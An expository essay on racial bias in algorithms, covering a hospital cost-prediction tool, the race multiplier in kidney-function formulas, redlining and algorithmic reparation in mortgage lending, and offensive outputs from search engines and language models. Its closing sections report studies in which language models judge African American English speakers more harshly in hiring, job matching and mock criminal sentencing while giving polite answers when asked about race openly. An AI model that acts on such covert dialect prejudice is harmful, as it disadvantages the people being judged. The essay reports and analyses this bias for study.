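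| Target the program predicts | Black share of the top 3% of scores | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic illnesses in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

If a programme had 1,000 places and filled them with the highest-scoring patients, an algorithm that predicted illness instead of total cost would give Black patients 267 places instead of 141. The 126 patients who lost their places would be healthier on average than those who replaced them, though some could still have benefited.

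Doctors corrected little of the bias. Black patients made up 19.2% of those enrolled. They would have made up 18.3% if the hospital had picked at random within each band of scores, and 26.9% if it had picked the patients with the worst predicted health in each band.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for 3.7 million patients and confirmed the bias. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic illnesses than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then suggested a target that combined health with cost. This cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the same input data and training method.

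### Benjamin's objection

In a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, Benjamin praised the researchers for finding the exact mechanism but objected to some of their language. They had written that Black patients "generate" lower costs, and that something about their interactions with the health system reduces their use of care. Benjamin answered that Black patients do not cost less "so much as they are valued less". She saw the problem as medicine's untrustworthiness rather than Black patients' distrust of it.

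On this account, the cost figures reflect unequal treatment. A developer who stops using them as a target makes the score fairer, but the hospital can keep treating Black patients as it did before. Benjamin imagined the program assessing Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 and was admitted to its segregated ward. Because hospitals had spent less on Black patients, the program would have underestimated the care she needed, and she would have died of cancer, much as she really did. Benjamin used the comparison to connect segregation with the apparently neutral systems she calls the New Jim Code.

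Despite the argument over wording, the two sides partly agree. Obermeyer and colleagues listed discrimination by doctors as a possible cause, alongside poverty, transport, jobs and child care. They also cited a trial in Oakland in which Black patients took up more preventive care when researchers randomly assigned them a Black doctor. The trial supports Benjamin, since changing the doctor changed how much care patients received. But Obermeyer and colleagues could not determine how much of the $1,801 gap came from the way doctors treat Black patients and how much from poverty. The answer matters for reform because better transport would not change how doctors treat their patients.

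Benjamin wanted researchers to build tools that assess how institutions produce risk, instead of only scoring individuals. A hospital could start by using its existing records to count how often each department refers Black and white patients with the same illness to a specialist, and publish the results.

In *Racism In, Racism Out*, LaRock and Batorsky (2021) similarly criticized "careful construction", the belief that the right technical adjustments will make an algorithm unbiased. They also pointed out that the repair depended on an unpaid collaboration that the company could end, and called for independent, mandatory and binding audits. This criticism is fair, because the 84% reduction came from a test on the company's data, and Obermeyer and colleagues could only hope that a future version of the product would include the change.

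LaRock and Batorsky also want institutions to consider doing without an algorithm, but the case for that is weaker here than in policing or pretrial detention. The hospital would still have a limited number of places and have to choose who gets them, and nobody in the study tested how doctors would choose without a score. The inclusion claim is also weak here, because a higher score leads to an offer of care rather than a search or an arrest.

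A better target can send existing help to sicker people, but it cannot create more places in the program or improve care for patients who don't get one. It may also miss some illness, because a condition enters the records only after somebody diagnoses it, and Black patients in the study made fewer outpatient visits than white patients (4.3 a year against 4.9) despite being sicker. The researchers did not follow patients to see whether a fairer score improved their health, so the study doesn't show how much of the harm a correction would remove.

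### The race multiplier in kidney tests

The cost algorithm was biased even though it did not use race. The kidney formula's developers included race to make the formula more accurate.

Doctors usually estimate kidney function from blood levels of creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys filter out, together with facts such as age and sex. The result is the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, and a lower number means worse kidney function. From 1999, the standard formula multiplied this number by about 1.21 if the patient was Black. A later version used 1.16, according to *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* (Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues, 2026).

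The reason was that people who identified as Black had higher creatinine levels in some studies, as HCPLive (2026) reports. The developers of the 1999 formula attributed this to Black people having more muscle on average. Newsday notes that some of these studies included few Black patients and that the theory about creatinine was false. Defenders of the multiplier said it made the estimates more precise and reduced statistical bias, and Healio's *Black patients coded non-Black in GFR estimation wait-listed earlier for kidney transplant* (2021) also describes this motive. The multiplier was thus itself meant to correct for a measured difference between racial groups.

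The multiplier did harm because of how doctors used the result. A patient can generally join the transplant waiting list once eGFR falls to 20, or when dialysis begins. Suppose a Black woman and a white woman both have a value of 18 before any adjustment. The white woman would qualify, but the Black woman's value would be multiplied by 1.16, giving 20.9, so she would not. She would have to wait until her unadjusted value fell to about 17.2, which the multiplier raises to 20. If she were losing three points a year, the drop from 20 to 17.2 would take about 11 months, during which a white patient in the same condition could already be moving up the list.

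Estimates of the usual delay vary. DocWire News' *Waitlist Eligibility and Racial Disparities in Access to Kidney Transplantation* reports a study that found a median of half a year, while Obayemi and colleagues cite a model that estimated 1.9 years. The damage came from the delay in joining the list. In the study Healio describes, classifying Black patients as non-Black got them onto the list earlier but did not change how soon their kidneys failed.

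In 2020 the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology set up a task force on whether to keep race in the formula for estimating kidney function. Some doctors thought removing race would be an unscientific concession to activists, while others thought sorting everyone into Black and non-Black lacked scientific merit. In 2021 the task force recommended a new formula without race. The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network, which sets the rules for American transplants, required race-free calculations for its waiting list from July 2022.

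### Giving back the waiting time

The new formula did not restore the years of waiting time that some patients had already lost. UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation* reports that the network's board voted unanimously in December 2022 to backdate these patients' waiting time. From January 2023, every kidney transplant centre had to search its list for Black patients who would have qualified earlier without the multiplier. One patient told Good Morning America that her starting date had moved from April 2019 to 2015.

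By June 2025, 21,119 Black patients had gained a median of 1.7 years of credited waiting time, according to BlackDoctor Pro's *Correcting Race-Based Kidney Equations Led to More Kidney Transplants for Black Candidates*. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that 7,484 of them had received a kidney. Some would have received one anyway, so this figure overstates the policy's effect.

Rohan Khazanchi and colleagues tried to isolate the policy's effect in a 2026 study of 181,314 transplant candidates by checking whether the trend in transplant rates changed abruptly when the policy began in January 2023 (HealthDay, 2026). The rate for Black patients immediately rose by 5.3 transplants per 1,000 listings and later levelled off (Black Enterprise, 2026). Something else that happened that month could have contributed, but a sudden rise when the policy began is good evidence that it worked.

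Khazanchi and colleagues found no significant change in the rate for other patients. The physician Ebony Boulware concluded that better care for Black patients had not harmed anyone else. That may be slightly too strong, because donated kidneys are scarce and moving one person up a list moves others down. The study included 2.2 times as many other patients as Black patients, so even if every additional kidney for Black patients would otherwise have gone to the other patients, the other patients' rate would have fallen by only about 2.4 per 1,000, which would be easy to miss. But if Black patients had waited longer because of a faulty formula, others had been getting kidneys sooner than they should have.

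### Surface fix or repair?

Changing the formula in 2022 was a technical fix, while backdating also compensated people for harm they had already suffered. Khazanchi called it a "reparative" approach in a statement from Boston Medical Center. The policy also had to use race. Only candidates registered as Black or African American are eligible, as Poff (2025) explains in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*. The network thus used race to decide who was eligible for the remedy, even though it had removed race from the medical estimate. Proposals for algorithmic reparation extend this approach much further.

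The remedy still missed many people. At Northwestern Medicine in Chicago, Obayemi and colleagues examined 274 Black patients whom the network had identified as possibly eligible. Only 109 received credit for waiting time, an average of 2.7 years each, and 27 of them had received a kidney by July 2024. Another 104 received no credit because the centre could not find old blood tests that proved they qualified. Nine had died before the review reached them, 26 had come off the list and 26 had already had a transplant.

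Earlier inequality can limit a later repair, as the missing tests show. Patients could prove that their kidneys had been bad enough years ago only if they had seen a doctor at the time and the centre could get the results. Members of racial minorities more often discover kidney disease only when they need emergency dialysis. Some clinics had also deleted results from the old formula. In 2025 the network's Minority Affairs Committee proposed that centres keep written procedures for finding old test results and tell patients the outcome. This would help patients whose results still exist.

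Inequality also remains among people whom the old formula never affected. White patients still had the highest transplant rate in Khazanchi's study. A kidney specialist told ConsultantLive that getting onto the list "remains the challenge". UCSF's *For Black patients, nixing ‘race adjustment’ may improve kidney transplant odds* cites some research that found kidney disease progresses faster in Black patients and that doctors refer them later. It also describes an earlier study by the epidemiologist Elaine Ku, which found that listing Black patients at a slightly higher level of kidney function than white patients might make access more equal. This would bring race back into the rules, this time to Black patients' advantage. Someone who wants a single threshold for everyone would reject it, even though a single threshold leaves access unequal.

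The cause claim is therefore right about most of the inequality in kidney care, but the correction measurably helped thousands of people. The kidney case counts against the legitimation claim. Within six months of requiring the fairer formula, the network had started to backdate waiting times, and two years later its committee was trying to close gaps in that policy. Reform has also spread to other tests. KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that more specialties and institutions are giving up tools that adjust for race.

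Even when race is taken out of a formula, researchers need it in the records of who gets a transplant to tell whether these changes work. Lapid reported for Reuters in March 2026 that recent efforts to stop collecting data on race in the national kidney registry could make remaining inequalities harder to monitor.

### Measuring places as well as people

Data on race can reveal a gap without showing what caused it. *Beyond Sensitive Attributes, ML Fairness Should Quantify Structural Injustice via Social Determinants* (Tang, London and colleagues, 2025), a position paper for the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, proposes measuring the surrounding conditions directly. It defines a social determinant as a feature of a place, institution or policy that social forces shape and that many people share, such as a district's school funding or air pollution. A postcode does not count, because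 it is only a label and a government cannot improve it the way it can improve the district's schools or air.

Their main medical example is breast-cancer screening at OSF HealthCare, a hospital group serving cities and rural areas. They used about 54,000 screening records and an index that ranks areas by deprivation. White women in the most deprived quarter had their first screening more than three years later on average than those in the least deprived quarter, and the difference in medians was nearly five years. The same screening guideline applied everywhere. An audit that compared only racial groups would have missed this gap because it was between white women.

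Tang and colleagues then simulated 10,000 screenings in a deprived area. With the area's existing pattern of screening ages, about 1,367 women were screened before or at the onset of cancer. With the better-off area's pattern, the number rose 7% to 1,461. The simulation counted any first screening before cancer began as an early detection, so earlier screening was almost certain to raise the number. Tang and colleagues say that the simulation does not show what caused the delays. It gives a rough idea of how much the delays matter, but a trial of free transport or mobile clinics would be much more useful for deciding what to do.

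They also warn that corrections based only on race can create new injustice, drawing on a mathematical model of college admissions rather than the screening data. In the model, a selective college reserves places for minority applicants. Poor applicants from outside the minority then compete with richer ones for fewer places, and may need higher scores than minority applicants from rich areas. This becomes more likely as the gap between rich and poor areas narrows and as the college reserves more places.

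The warning depends on Tang and colleagues' strong assumption that race makes no difference to how well prepared applicants are once the model accounts for where they live. They assume this to simplify the mathematics, and acknowledge that discrimination also occurs within a single school. The assumption would be risky in medicine, where two patients from the same street may see the same doctor and get different treatment. Researchers can avoid choosing between race and place by measuring both.

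A deprivation index can miss an important barrier. Obayemi and colleagues used one to compare the Black patients at Northwestern who gained waiting time with those who did not, and the two groups' scores were almost identical (54.8 and 56.0 out of 100). Many of the patients who gained no time had missed out because no one could find an old blood test, which the index did not capture.

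## Mortgage lending and the proposal for algorithmic reparation

The transplant network gave Black patients back the waiting time they had lost because of a biased formula. Some critics of fairness research want developers to repair racial injustice on a much larger scale, an approach they call algorithmic reparation. Mortgage lending is a good case for examining the idea because historians have documented the discrimination, much of the loss was financial, and researchers have estimated what part of a repair would cost.

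### How redlining became a wealth gap

In the 1930s a federal agency, the Home Owners' Loan Corporation, mapped American cities and graded neighbourhoods from A ("Best") to D ("Hazardous") by the risk of lending there. It gave Black neighbourhoods a D. The Federal Housing Administration (FHA) refused to insure mortgages in such places, a practice that became known as redlining. Private owners also wrote covenants that kept Black buyers out of white districts. Congress outlawed redlining in 1968, but in the decades before that, many white families had bought homes with federal help, and they could pass the gains on to their children.

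In 2019, median wealth was $184,000 for white people and $23,000 for Black people, according to Federal Reserve figures cited in *Beyond Fairness* (So, Lohia and colleagues, 2022). The homeownership gap was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

So and colleagues used census data from 1940 to 2016 to compare each D-graded neighbourhood with similar neighbourhoods within 15 kilometres that had better grades. They estimated that in the 1940s, a home in a D-graded area returned 16 to 20 percentage points less over ten years than a comparable home nearby. The difference disappeared after the 1968 ban and for a time reversed, but after the foreclosure crisis of 2008 it was about as large as before the ban.

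After 1968, non-white homeownership also rose more in the D-graded areas, to about 10 points above the comparison areas. But homes there were worth less, and lenders later targeted the same districts with expensive subprime loans. The historian Keeanga-Yamahtta Taylor calls this "predatory inclusion". It is a non-computing example of the inclusion claim, since access to credit exposed Black buyers to a new way of losing money.

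The maps alone did not cause all of this. The agency that drew them refinanced many Black borrowers' mortgages, and a D grade partly reflected existing poverty and prejudice. For this reason, So and colleagues treat the grades as a sign of how officials and lenders saw a neighbourhood, and acknowledge that their comparison may miss other differences between areas.

### Why equal treatment passes the gap on

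Mortgage lenders look closely at two ratios. The loan-to-value ratio is the loan divided by the price of the home, so someone who borrows $160,000 to buy a $200,000 home has a ratio of 80%. The debt-to-income ratio is the share of a person's income that goes to debt payments. People from families with little wealth tend to have smaller deposits and larger debts, which makes both ratios worse. A program that doesn't use race can still turn them down more often.

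Some research that So and colleagues cite found that online lenders approved white and non-white applicants at equal rates when their finances were similar, but that Black and Hispanic borrowers paid more interest than similar white borrowers. Equal treatment is therefore still incomplete.

Two groups of 100 families, A and B, have the same incomes and want to buy $200,000 homes. Past discrimination has left every family in group B with $10,000 less in savings than it would otherwise have. Without that loss, the groups would be identical.

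| Savings | Families in group A | Families in group B |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 40 | 0 |
| $40,000 | 30 | 40 |
| $30,000 | 20 | 30 |
| $20,000 | 10 | 20 |
| $10,000 | 0 | 10 |

The lender approves anyone who can put down $40,000, so 70 families in group A and 40 in group B qualify. It treats families with equal savings equally. But if the homes rise in value by half over ten years, each owner gains $100,000. The average gain is $70,000 per family in group A and $40,000 in group B, which adds $30,000 to the original $10,000 gap and brings it to $40,000.

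To achieve demographic parity, the lender could accept a $30,000 deposit from group B and approve 70 families in each group. The 30 extra buyers would each owe $170,000 and make higher repayments. The lender could also achieve parity by demanding $50,000 from group A, which would leave 40 approvals in each group and help nobody.

Under a reparative rule, the government or the lender would pay every family in group B the lost $10,000, at a total cost of $1 million, and the deposit would stay at $40,000 for everyone.

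| Rule | Approved in A | Approved in B | Largest loan | Gap in average savings before buying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | 70 | 40 | $160,000 | $10,000 |
| Demographic parity, with a lower deposit for B | 70 | 70 | $170,000 | $10,000 |
| Reparative payment | 70 | 70 | $160,000 | None |

Demographic parity cannot distinguish the last two rules, although only one of them repays the loss, which supports the scope claim. The payment also eases the conflict between fairness tests, which arises because groups have different base rates. *Algorithmic Fairness in Performative Policy Learning* (2024) shows that a policymaker who can make outcomes equally common in both groups can satisfy several normally incompatible tests at once. It also shows that policymakers don't always have that much control.

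### Repair instead of fairness

Davis, Williams and Yang made the general case in *Algorithmic Reparation* (2021). They accuse fair machine learning of "algorithmic idealism", meaning that it assumes a society that mostly rewards merit. On that assumption, unfairness comes from prejudiced people and faulty statistics, and a developer can correct for both. They argue that if society is unequal throughout, a program that ignores race or balances its errors across racial groups will keep reproducing the inequality. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) similarly describes most technical fairness methods as small-scale "ideal theorizing", or reasoning that starts by imagining a just world.

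The charge fits some methods better than others. A calibrated score takes the existing gap in outcomes as given, so it would not change the $40,000 deposit rule. Demographic parity requires no assumption about merit, because it does not depend on how much anyone has saved. Researchers can also use a fairness metric without believing that society is fair, as Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan do.

A reparative program would openly use race, gender and other characteristics to favour people society has held back. Amazon's abandoned hiring program left out gender but still marked down graduates of women's colleges. *Algorithmic Reparation* suggests giving extra weight to women, trans and non-binary applicants, with further adjustments for characteristics such as race and age, and perhaps lowering scores that reflect stereotypes of white masculinity. In criminal courts, it suggests a higher risk threshold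 for Black defendants. If a reparative hiring program proved unworkable, Davis and colleagues would want employers to stop using machine learning in hiring.

A developer who wanted equal error rates might also raise the threshold for Black defendants, but would stop once the rates matched. Reparation could go further because it aims to undo the inequality behind the scores, though it is harder to say when that work would be finished.

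Legal reparations usually require an identifiable wrongdoer and a traceable injury. Davis and colleagues drop both requirements because structural harm seldom has either. In doing so, they turn Freeman's complaint about fault and causation into a design principle. To put it into practice, they suggest that archivists help choose training data and that affected communities help design the programs. They report no results from a working reparative system.

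Davis and Williams (2026) expand the argument in *The Injustice of Fairness*, which includes two speculative designs, a dating app for Black women and femmes called Pik and a legal framework called "Power-to-Prove". These designs can make an aim clearer, but only a trial could show whether they would leave people better off.

### The price of reversing a refusal

A second study by So and colleagues came closer to a test, using American lenders' public records of mortgage decisions in 2020. They trained a model that did not use race to predict whether an applicant would get a prime loan, one with an interest rate less than 1.5 percentage points above a benchmark. For each Black applicant the model turned down, they looked for a cut in the loan-to-value or debt-to-income ratio that would reverse the decision. For example, if someone needed to borrow 80% of the price of a $100,000 home instead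 of 85%, the cost was $5,000.

| | Conventional loans | FHA-insured loans |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants the model refused | 41,830 | 52,973 |
| Refusals that financial help could reverse | 39,028 (93%) | 45,055 (85%) |
| Total help with deposits | $891 million | None |
| Total help with debts, per month | $3.6 million | $26 million |

For conventional loans, help with a deposit cost $41,256 on average, and help with debts cost $205 a month. The totals imply that about 21,600 people needed help with a deposit and 17,500 needed help with debts. FHA-insured loans require a deposit of only 3.5%, and a larger deposit never changed the model's output.

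So and colleagues used the same method to assess a real programme in Evanston, a city near Chicago, which offers $25,000 for housing to Black people who lived there between 1919 and 1968, or whose ancestors did. They estimated that in the surrounding county, putting the money towards a deposit would reverse only 27% of refusals for conventional loans, while using it to pay debts over two years would reverse 67% of refusals for FHA-insured loans. If Evanston mainly wants to help people buy homes, it should consider letting them use the money to pay down debts.

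This is a promising use of prediction, because it evaluates a policy instead of a person. The figures are rough, though, because the public records contain no credit scores, lenders follow different rules, and the study leaves out people who expected a refusal and never applied. The study also predicts who would get a loan, not who could keep up the payments. Research cited by So and colleagues attributes foreclosures more to bad loan terms than to the borrowers, which is some reassurance, but a pilot programme would need to follow buyers for years.

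In a later study, *Race-neutral vs race-conscious* (2023), So and D'Ignazio modelled special purpose credit programmes, which offer disadvantaged groups loans on better terms. They estimated that, if available nationally, programmes that selected people by race would be two to three times as effective as the existing alternatives at narrowing the racial gap in housing wealth. Programmes that select by income or neighbourhood also help many white families and miss some Black ones.

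### What American law allows

In *Reconciling Legal and Technical Approaches to Algorithmic Bias* (2021), Xiang describes two principles in antidiscrimination law. Anti-classification forbids treating people differently by race. Anti-subordination aims to dismantle racial hierarchies, even if that means taking race into account. American law leans strongly towards anti-classification, so Xiang warns that courts could allow biased programs while forbidding corrections that use data on race.

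In 2023 the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Although the case was about universities, it makes a lending program that adds points for race much harder to defend. The Court still accepted that remedying specific, identified cases of illegal discrimination could justify using race.

Some scholars have tried to fit reparation into that narrow space. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, had already proposed letting an institution correct its program for past discrimination if evidence traces that discrimination to the institution. *Race as Evidence* (2026) would use race as historical evidence that the government injured particular people at a particular time and place. Evanston's residence rule works similarly. But Ho and Xiang concede that many biased actions would go unremedied because nobody can trace who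 was responsible. These proposals bring back the requirements that Davis and colleagues wanted to escape, so although they have the best chance in court, they would probably repair less harm than other forms of reparation.

Kim (2022) argues in *Race-Aware Algorithms* that many corrections need no special justification because they are not affirmative action. Building a model involves many choices, and several models may predict equally well but favour different individuals. Since no single model is the correct one, a white applicant who would have done better under an earlier version had no right to it. On this view, a developer who notices a racial gap and responds by collecting better data or choosing a better target has removed an unfair obstacle without discriminating against anyone.

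Kim's argument would protect the hospital program's switch from predicting cost to predicting illness. It would also protect a lender that started counting years of paid rent as evidence of reliability for applicants of every race. It gives much less protection to a lower deposit for Black buyers, since Kim accepts that some uses of race are probably illegal, so it defends bias mitigation better than reparation. Kim also wrote before the 2023 ruling.

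### Washington's change of position

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a 1970s law, lets lenders create special purpose credit programmes. Federal rules under the Act also long banned lending practices that had discriminatory effects and no legitimate business justification, even if the lender meant no harm. Lawyers call such effects disparate impact.

A Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) rule that took effect on 21 July 2026 changed both policies. It removes disparate impact from Regulation B and stops for-profit lenders from using certain protected characteristics to define who qualifies for special purpose credit, according to Venable's *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). The bureau reasoned partly that the Supreme Court has not accepted disparate-impact claims under every antidiscrimination law, as Winthrop & Weinstine's *CFPB Finalizes Rule to Eliminate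 Disparate Impact from Regulation B* (2026) explains. The Court accepted them in 2015 under the Fair Housing Act, which also covers mortgages.

In August, seven federal agencies withdrew 2022 guidance that had encouraged special purpose credit (Volkova (2026), in *Federal agencies reverse Biden-era credit guidance*). Some banks had already ended their programmes, according to Place (2026), in *Banks ended aid to minority borrowers before official ban*. The National Fair Housing Alliance replied that Congress had allowed these programmes in the Act itself (Smith (2026), in *NFHA Statement Condemning Federal Rollback of Special Purpose Credit Programs*). On 29 October, the National Urban League and a Massachusetts housing group filed the second lawsuit seeking to overturn the CFPB's rule, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

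Lenders also complain of contradictory demands, a conflict close to the one Xiang predicted. The Mortgage Bankers Association sued in September to block New Jersey's own disparate-impact rule, arguing that it pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero (2026), in *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

Restoring the old federal rule would help against arbitrary practices but probably would not affect the deposit in the example. A lender could justify it on business grounds, because borrowers with larger deposits default less often.

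### Public support and the size of the debt

Reparative programs would also face political opposition. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with 1,193 people, one about hiring and one about bail. Participants read about a program that favoured historically marginalised groups, favoured privileged groups or treated everyone equally, or they were not told whom it favoured. People of all political views and races liked equal treatment and disliked favouring the privileged.

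Participants disagreed about favouring the marginalised. In hiring, liberals rated it as highly as equal treatment, while conservatives thought it as unfair as favouring the privileged. In bail decisions, the split was between racial minorities and the majority. Telling participants about past and present discrimination did not change their views of such programmes. The descriptions named no groups, and the researchers trace much of the disagreement to different beliefs about who, if anyone, is marginalised. An advocate can reply that reparations are owed even if they are unpopular, but a public programme like Evanston's needs votes to pass.

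Someone also has to decide how much to pay. Evanston chose to offer $25,000. The average deposit payment needed to get someone a loan was $41,256 in So and colleagues' work, and the gap in median wealth was $161,000. None of these figures measures what discrimination took from a particular family. The transplant network could calculate each patient's lost time from old blood tests, but few families have comparable records of the home they could not buy.

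Courts often award damages for losses they can only estimate, so uncertainty about the amount does not justify paying nothing. But that uncertainty is a good reason to keep the decision out of a lender's private code. If a developer adds 20 points to some applicants' scores, neither the people who benefit nor those who lose out can easily challenge the number, whereas an elected council that sets a payment in public has to defend the amount.

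### Repair, reform and abolition

The effect of even a generous payment might not last. In the earlier example, suppose that after the $10,000 payments, homes in the areas where group B can buy rise in value by only a quarter, while group A's homes rise by half. Seventy families in each group own homes, but the average gain per family is $70,000 in group A and $35,000 in group B. So and colleagues cite historical research by the economist Ellora Derenoncourt and others suggesting that even large one-off reparations might not close the wealth gap, because Black and white Americans accumulate wealth at different rates.

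The argument that fairness work leaves the causes of racism in place therefore applies to repair by lenders as well as to fairer software. Shelterforce (2025), a housing publication, discusses reparative programmes alongside reforms of the housing market itself, such as more public housing, stronger tenant protections and an end to the tax deduction for mortgage interest, which mostly benefits high earners. These reforms could reach families who will never buy a home, but they are slow and would not specifically repay the people whom redlining harmed, so there is a case for pursuing them together with reparative programmes.

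Algorithmic reparation would mostly redirect institutions' resources, whereas abolitionists want to shrink the police and prisons. Redirection makes more sense in lending, because the people a bank refuses usually want the loan, and closing the bank would not help them buy a home.

The two programmes agree more on criminal justice. *Algorithmic Reparation* calls for programs that keep Black men out of prison and police out of Black communities, and it allows for scrapping systems that cannot serve these aims. But a court that raised its risk threshold for Black defendants would still jail those who scored above it, which an abolitionist would oppose.

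## Search engines and language models: removing offensive outputs

When a search engine or a language model produces something racist, the company that runs it can often just block that output, whereas a lender that wanted to repair past discrimination would have to spend money on it. Blocking the output helps the people it would have insulted, but the program may still be biased in less obvious ways.

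### "Black girls" and missing gorillas

In 2011 Safiya Noble searched Google for "black girls". The top result was a pornographic site, and sexualised results filled much of the first page. Noble wrote about this in a magazine in 2012, and later that year pornography no longer dominated the results for "black girls". Searches for Asian and Latina girls kept returning sexualised pages for some time.

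In *Algorithms of Oppression*, Noble attributed the original results to advertising and ownership. Google makes most of its money from advertisers, and businesses such as pornography companies can afford to design their pages to rank highly. Black girls had no comparable money or influence, so they could not control what appeared when people searched for them. Yet many people trust a search engine as they would a public library. Noble wanted governments to regulate search companies and pay for public alternatives.

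The evidence for this explanation is partly circumstantial, because outsiders could not see how Google ranked pages. Pornography may have come first because many people who typed those words wanted it, in which case a search engine without advertising could have produced the same page. But the results Noble had criticised in public improved sooner than similar results for other girls, which fits her account. The correction was worth having for any Black girl who looked up girls like herself, though it did not change Google's business.

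Google Photos is a clearer example of suppressing an output. In 2015 the app, which sorts pictures by subject, labelled photographs of the Black software developer Jacky Alciné and a friend as "gorillas". Google apologised and removed the label. In 2018 Wired tested the app on a large collection of animal pictures and found that searches for "gorilla", "chimp" and "monkey" returned nothing. The New York Times found much the same in 2023. Blocking the label reliably prevents the insult, with the minor drawback that people can't search for their pictures of gorillas. It does not make the program any better at telling people from apes. The program may have improved since, but outsiders can't check while Google blocks the label.

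### How developers train a model not to offend

A language model can express the same idea in countless ways, so blocking a few words will not do. Developers change its training instead.

A language model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text, much of it from the web. It picks up the associations in that text, including insults and parodies of Black speech. Developers filter out some offensive pages before this training, and afterwards they train the model further on people's preferences. *AI for Abolition?* (Wang, Epps and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. The model writes several answers to the same question, people rank them, and a second program, the reward model, learns to predict the rankings. Developers then adjust (fine-tune) the language model so that its answers get higher predicted scores. Some developers skip the reward model and train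 directly on the ranked answers. Others have an AI system judge the answers against a written list of principles, called a constitution. These methods are all forms of alignment training, which aims to make a model behave as its developers intend.

If someone asks a model what Black people are like, raters will prefer a respectful answer to an insulting one, and training will make the insult rare. But suppose two people ask for career advice, one in African American English and one in standard English, and the model suggests that the first become a cook and the second an economist. Raters compare answers to the same question, so a rater who reads only one of these conversations has nothing to object to. The bias shows only when someone compares the answers that different people get.

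Filtering can also do harm. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research in which filters disproportionately removed African American English, which makes up 0.007% to 0.18% of the documents in major training collections. It also cites a finding that reward models often give text in this dialect lower scores.

### One message in two dialects

African American English has its own consistent grammar. For example, "He be late" means he is usually late, not that he is late now. Linguists have long studied attitudes to dialects with the matched-guise technique, in which people listen to recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers' characters.

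Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, adapted this technique to language models. They took 2,019 tweets in African American English and a translation of each into standard English. They put each text into a sentence such as "a person who says [the text] tends to be" and recorded how probable the model made various adjectives as the next word. The prompts never mentioned race. For the paired texts, they could then measure how strongly a model linked an adjective with the dialect:

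association = the average, over all pairs, of log(probability after the African American English text ÷ probability after the standard English text)

If "lazy" had a probability of 3% after the first text and 2% after the second, that pair would contribute log(1.5), or about 0.41. An average of zero would mean the dialect made no overall difference. Hofmann and colleagues also got similar results with unpaired tweets, which are more realistic because speakers of different dialects often write about different things.

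The researchers tested 12 versions of GPT2, RoBERTa, T5, GPT3.5 and GPT4. The adjectives came from a series of studies, beginning in 1933, that had asked Americans to pick words describing ethnic groups. "Ignorant", "lazy" and "stupid" were among the five adjectives that GPT2, RoBERTa and T5 linked most strongly with African American English, and among the top five that people had chosen for African Americans in 1933 and 1951. Overall, the models' associations with the dialect were more negative than the stereotypes in any of the human studies. When the researchers asked the models openly about African Americans, the top adjectives were much more positive, and those from GPT3.5 and GPT4 were all positive, such as "brilliant".

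The researchers then asked the models to match speakers with jobs. The jobs with the weakest links to African American English, such as professor, psychologist and economist, mostly required a degree. Those with the strongest links included cook, soldier, guard and several in music and entertainment. The strength of the link accounted for about 19% of the variation in the jobs' prestige.

In a third set of tests, the models decided imaginary criminal cases in which the only evidence was a text by the defendant.

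| Decision | African American English | Standard English |
|---|---|---|
| Convict of an unspecified crime | 68.7% | 62.1% |
| Sentence to death for first-degree murder | 27.7% | 22.8% |

In 1,000 such murder cases, the dialect would lead to 49 more death sentences. No real court would decide a case on an unrelated tweet, so these figures do not predict what a model would do with a full case file, but they do show that dialect alone can change a decision. Hofmann and colleagues also tested Appalachian English and garbled text, and neither accounted for the results, so a general bias against non-standard writing does not seem to explain the effect.

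They then compared GPT3 with its successor GPT3.5, which, unlike GPT3, had been trained on human ratings. The strength of the overt stereotypes fell from 0.135 to −0.119, while that of the covert ones went from 0.153 to 0.187, a difference that could easily be chance. So the training widened the gap between what the model wrote about Black people and how it rated their dialect, but there is no good evidence that it made the covert prejudice worse. This part of the study used one pair of models and nine prompts, so it could also have missed a moderate improvement.

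Larger models processed African American English better and showed less overt prejudice but more covert prejudice. A model that understands a dialect better is therefore not necessarily fairer to the people who use it.

Hofmann and colleagues compare their results to "colour-blind" racism, in which people avoid talking about race but still think badly of Black people. The comparison fits the outputs well, though the cause is different. A person may hide a prejudice to protect their reputation, while the model's training rewarded polite answers and did little to change its other judgements.

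### Tests on newer models

The newest model in that study was GPT4, which OpenAI released in 2023. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 later models from nine organisations, including GPT-5 and Claude Haiku 4.5. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about people in 211 short biographies that differed only in the person's name. In the other, they judged 35 pairs of texts with the same content in the two dialects.

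All 19 models rated people with Black names as more hireable than people with white names, by an average of 3 percentage points. But when the text was in African American English, all 19 rated its writer as less hireable, by an average of 31 points. The models were also 77 points less likely to call the text professional, and 16 of them rated its writer as less intelligent. Even the ratings based on names were not favourable overall, and people with Black names scored 6 points lower on self-discipline.

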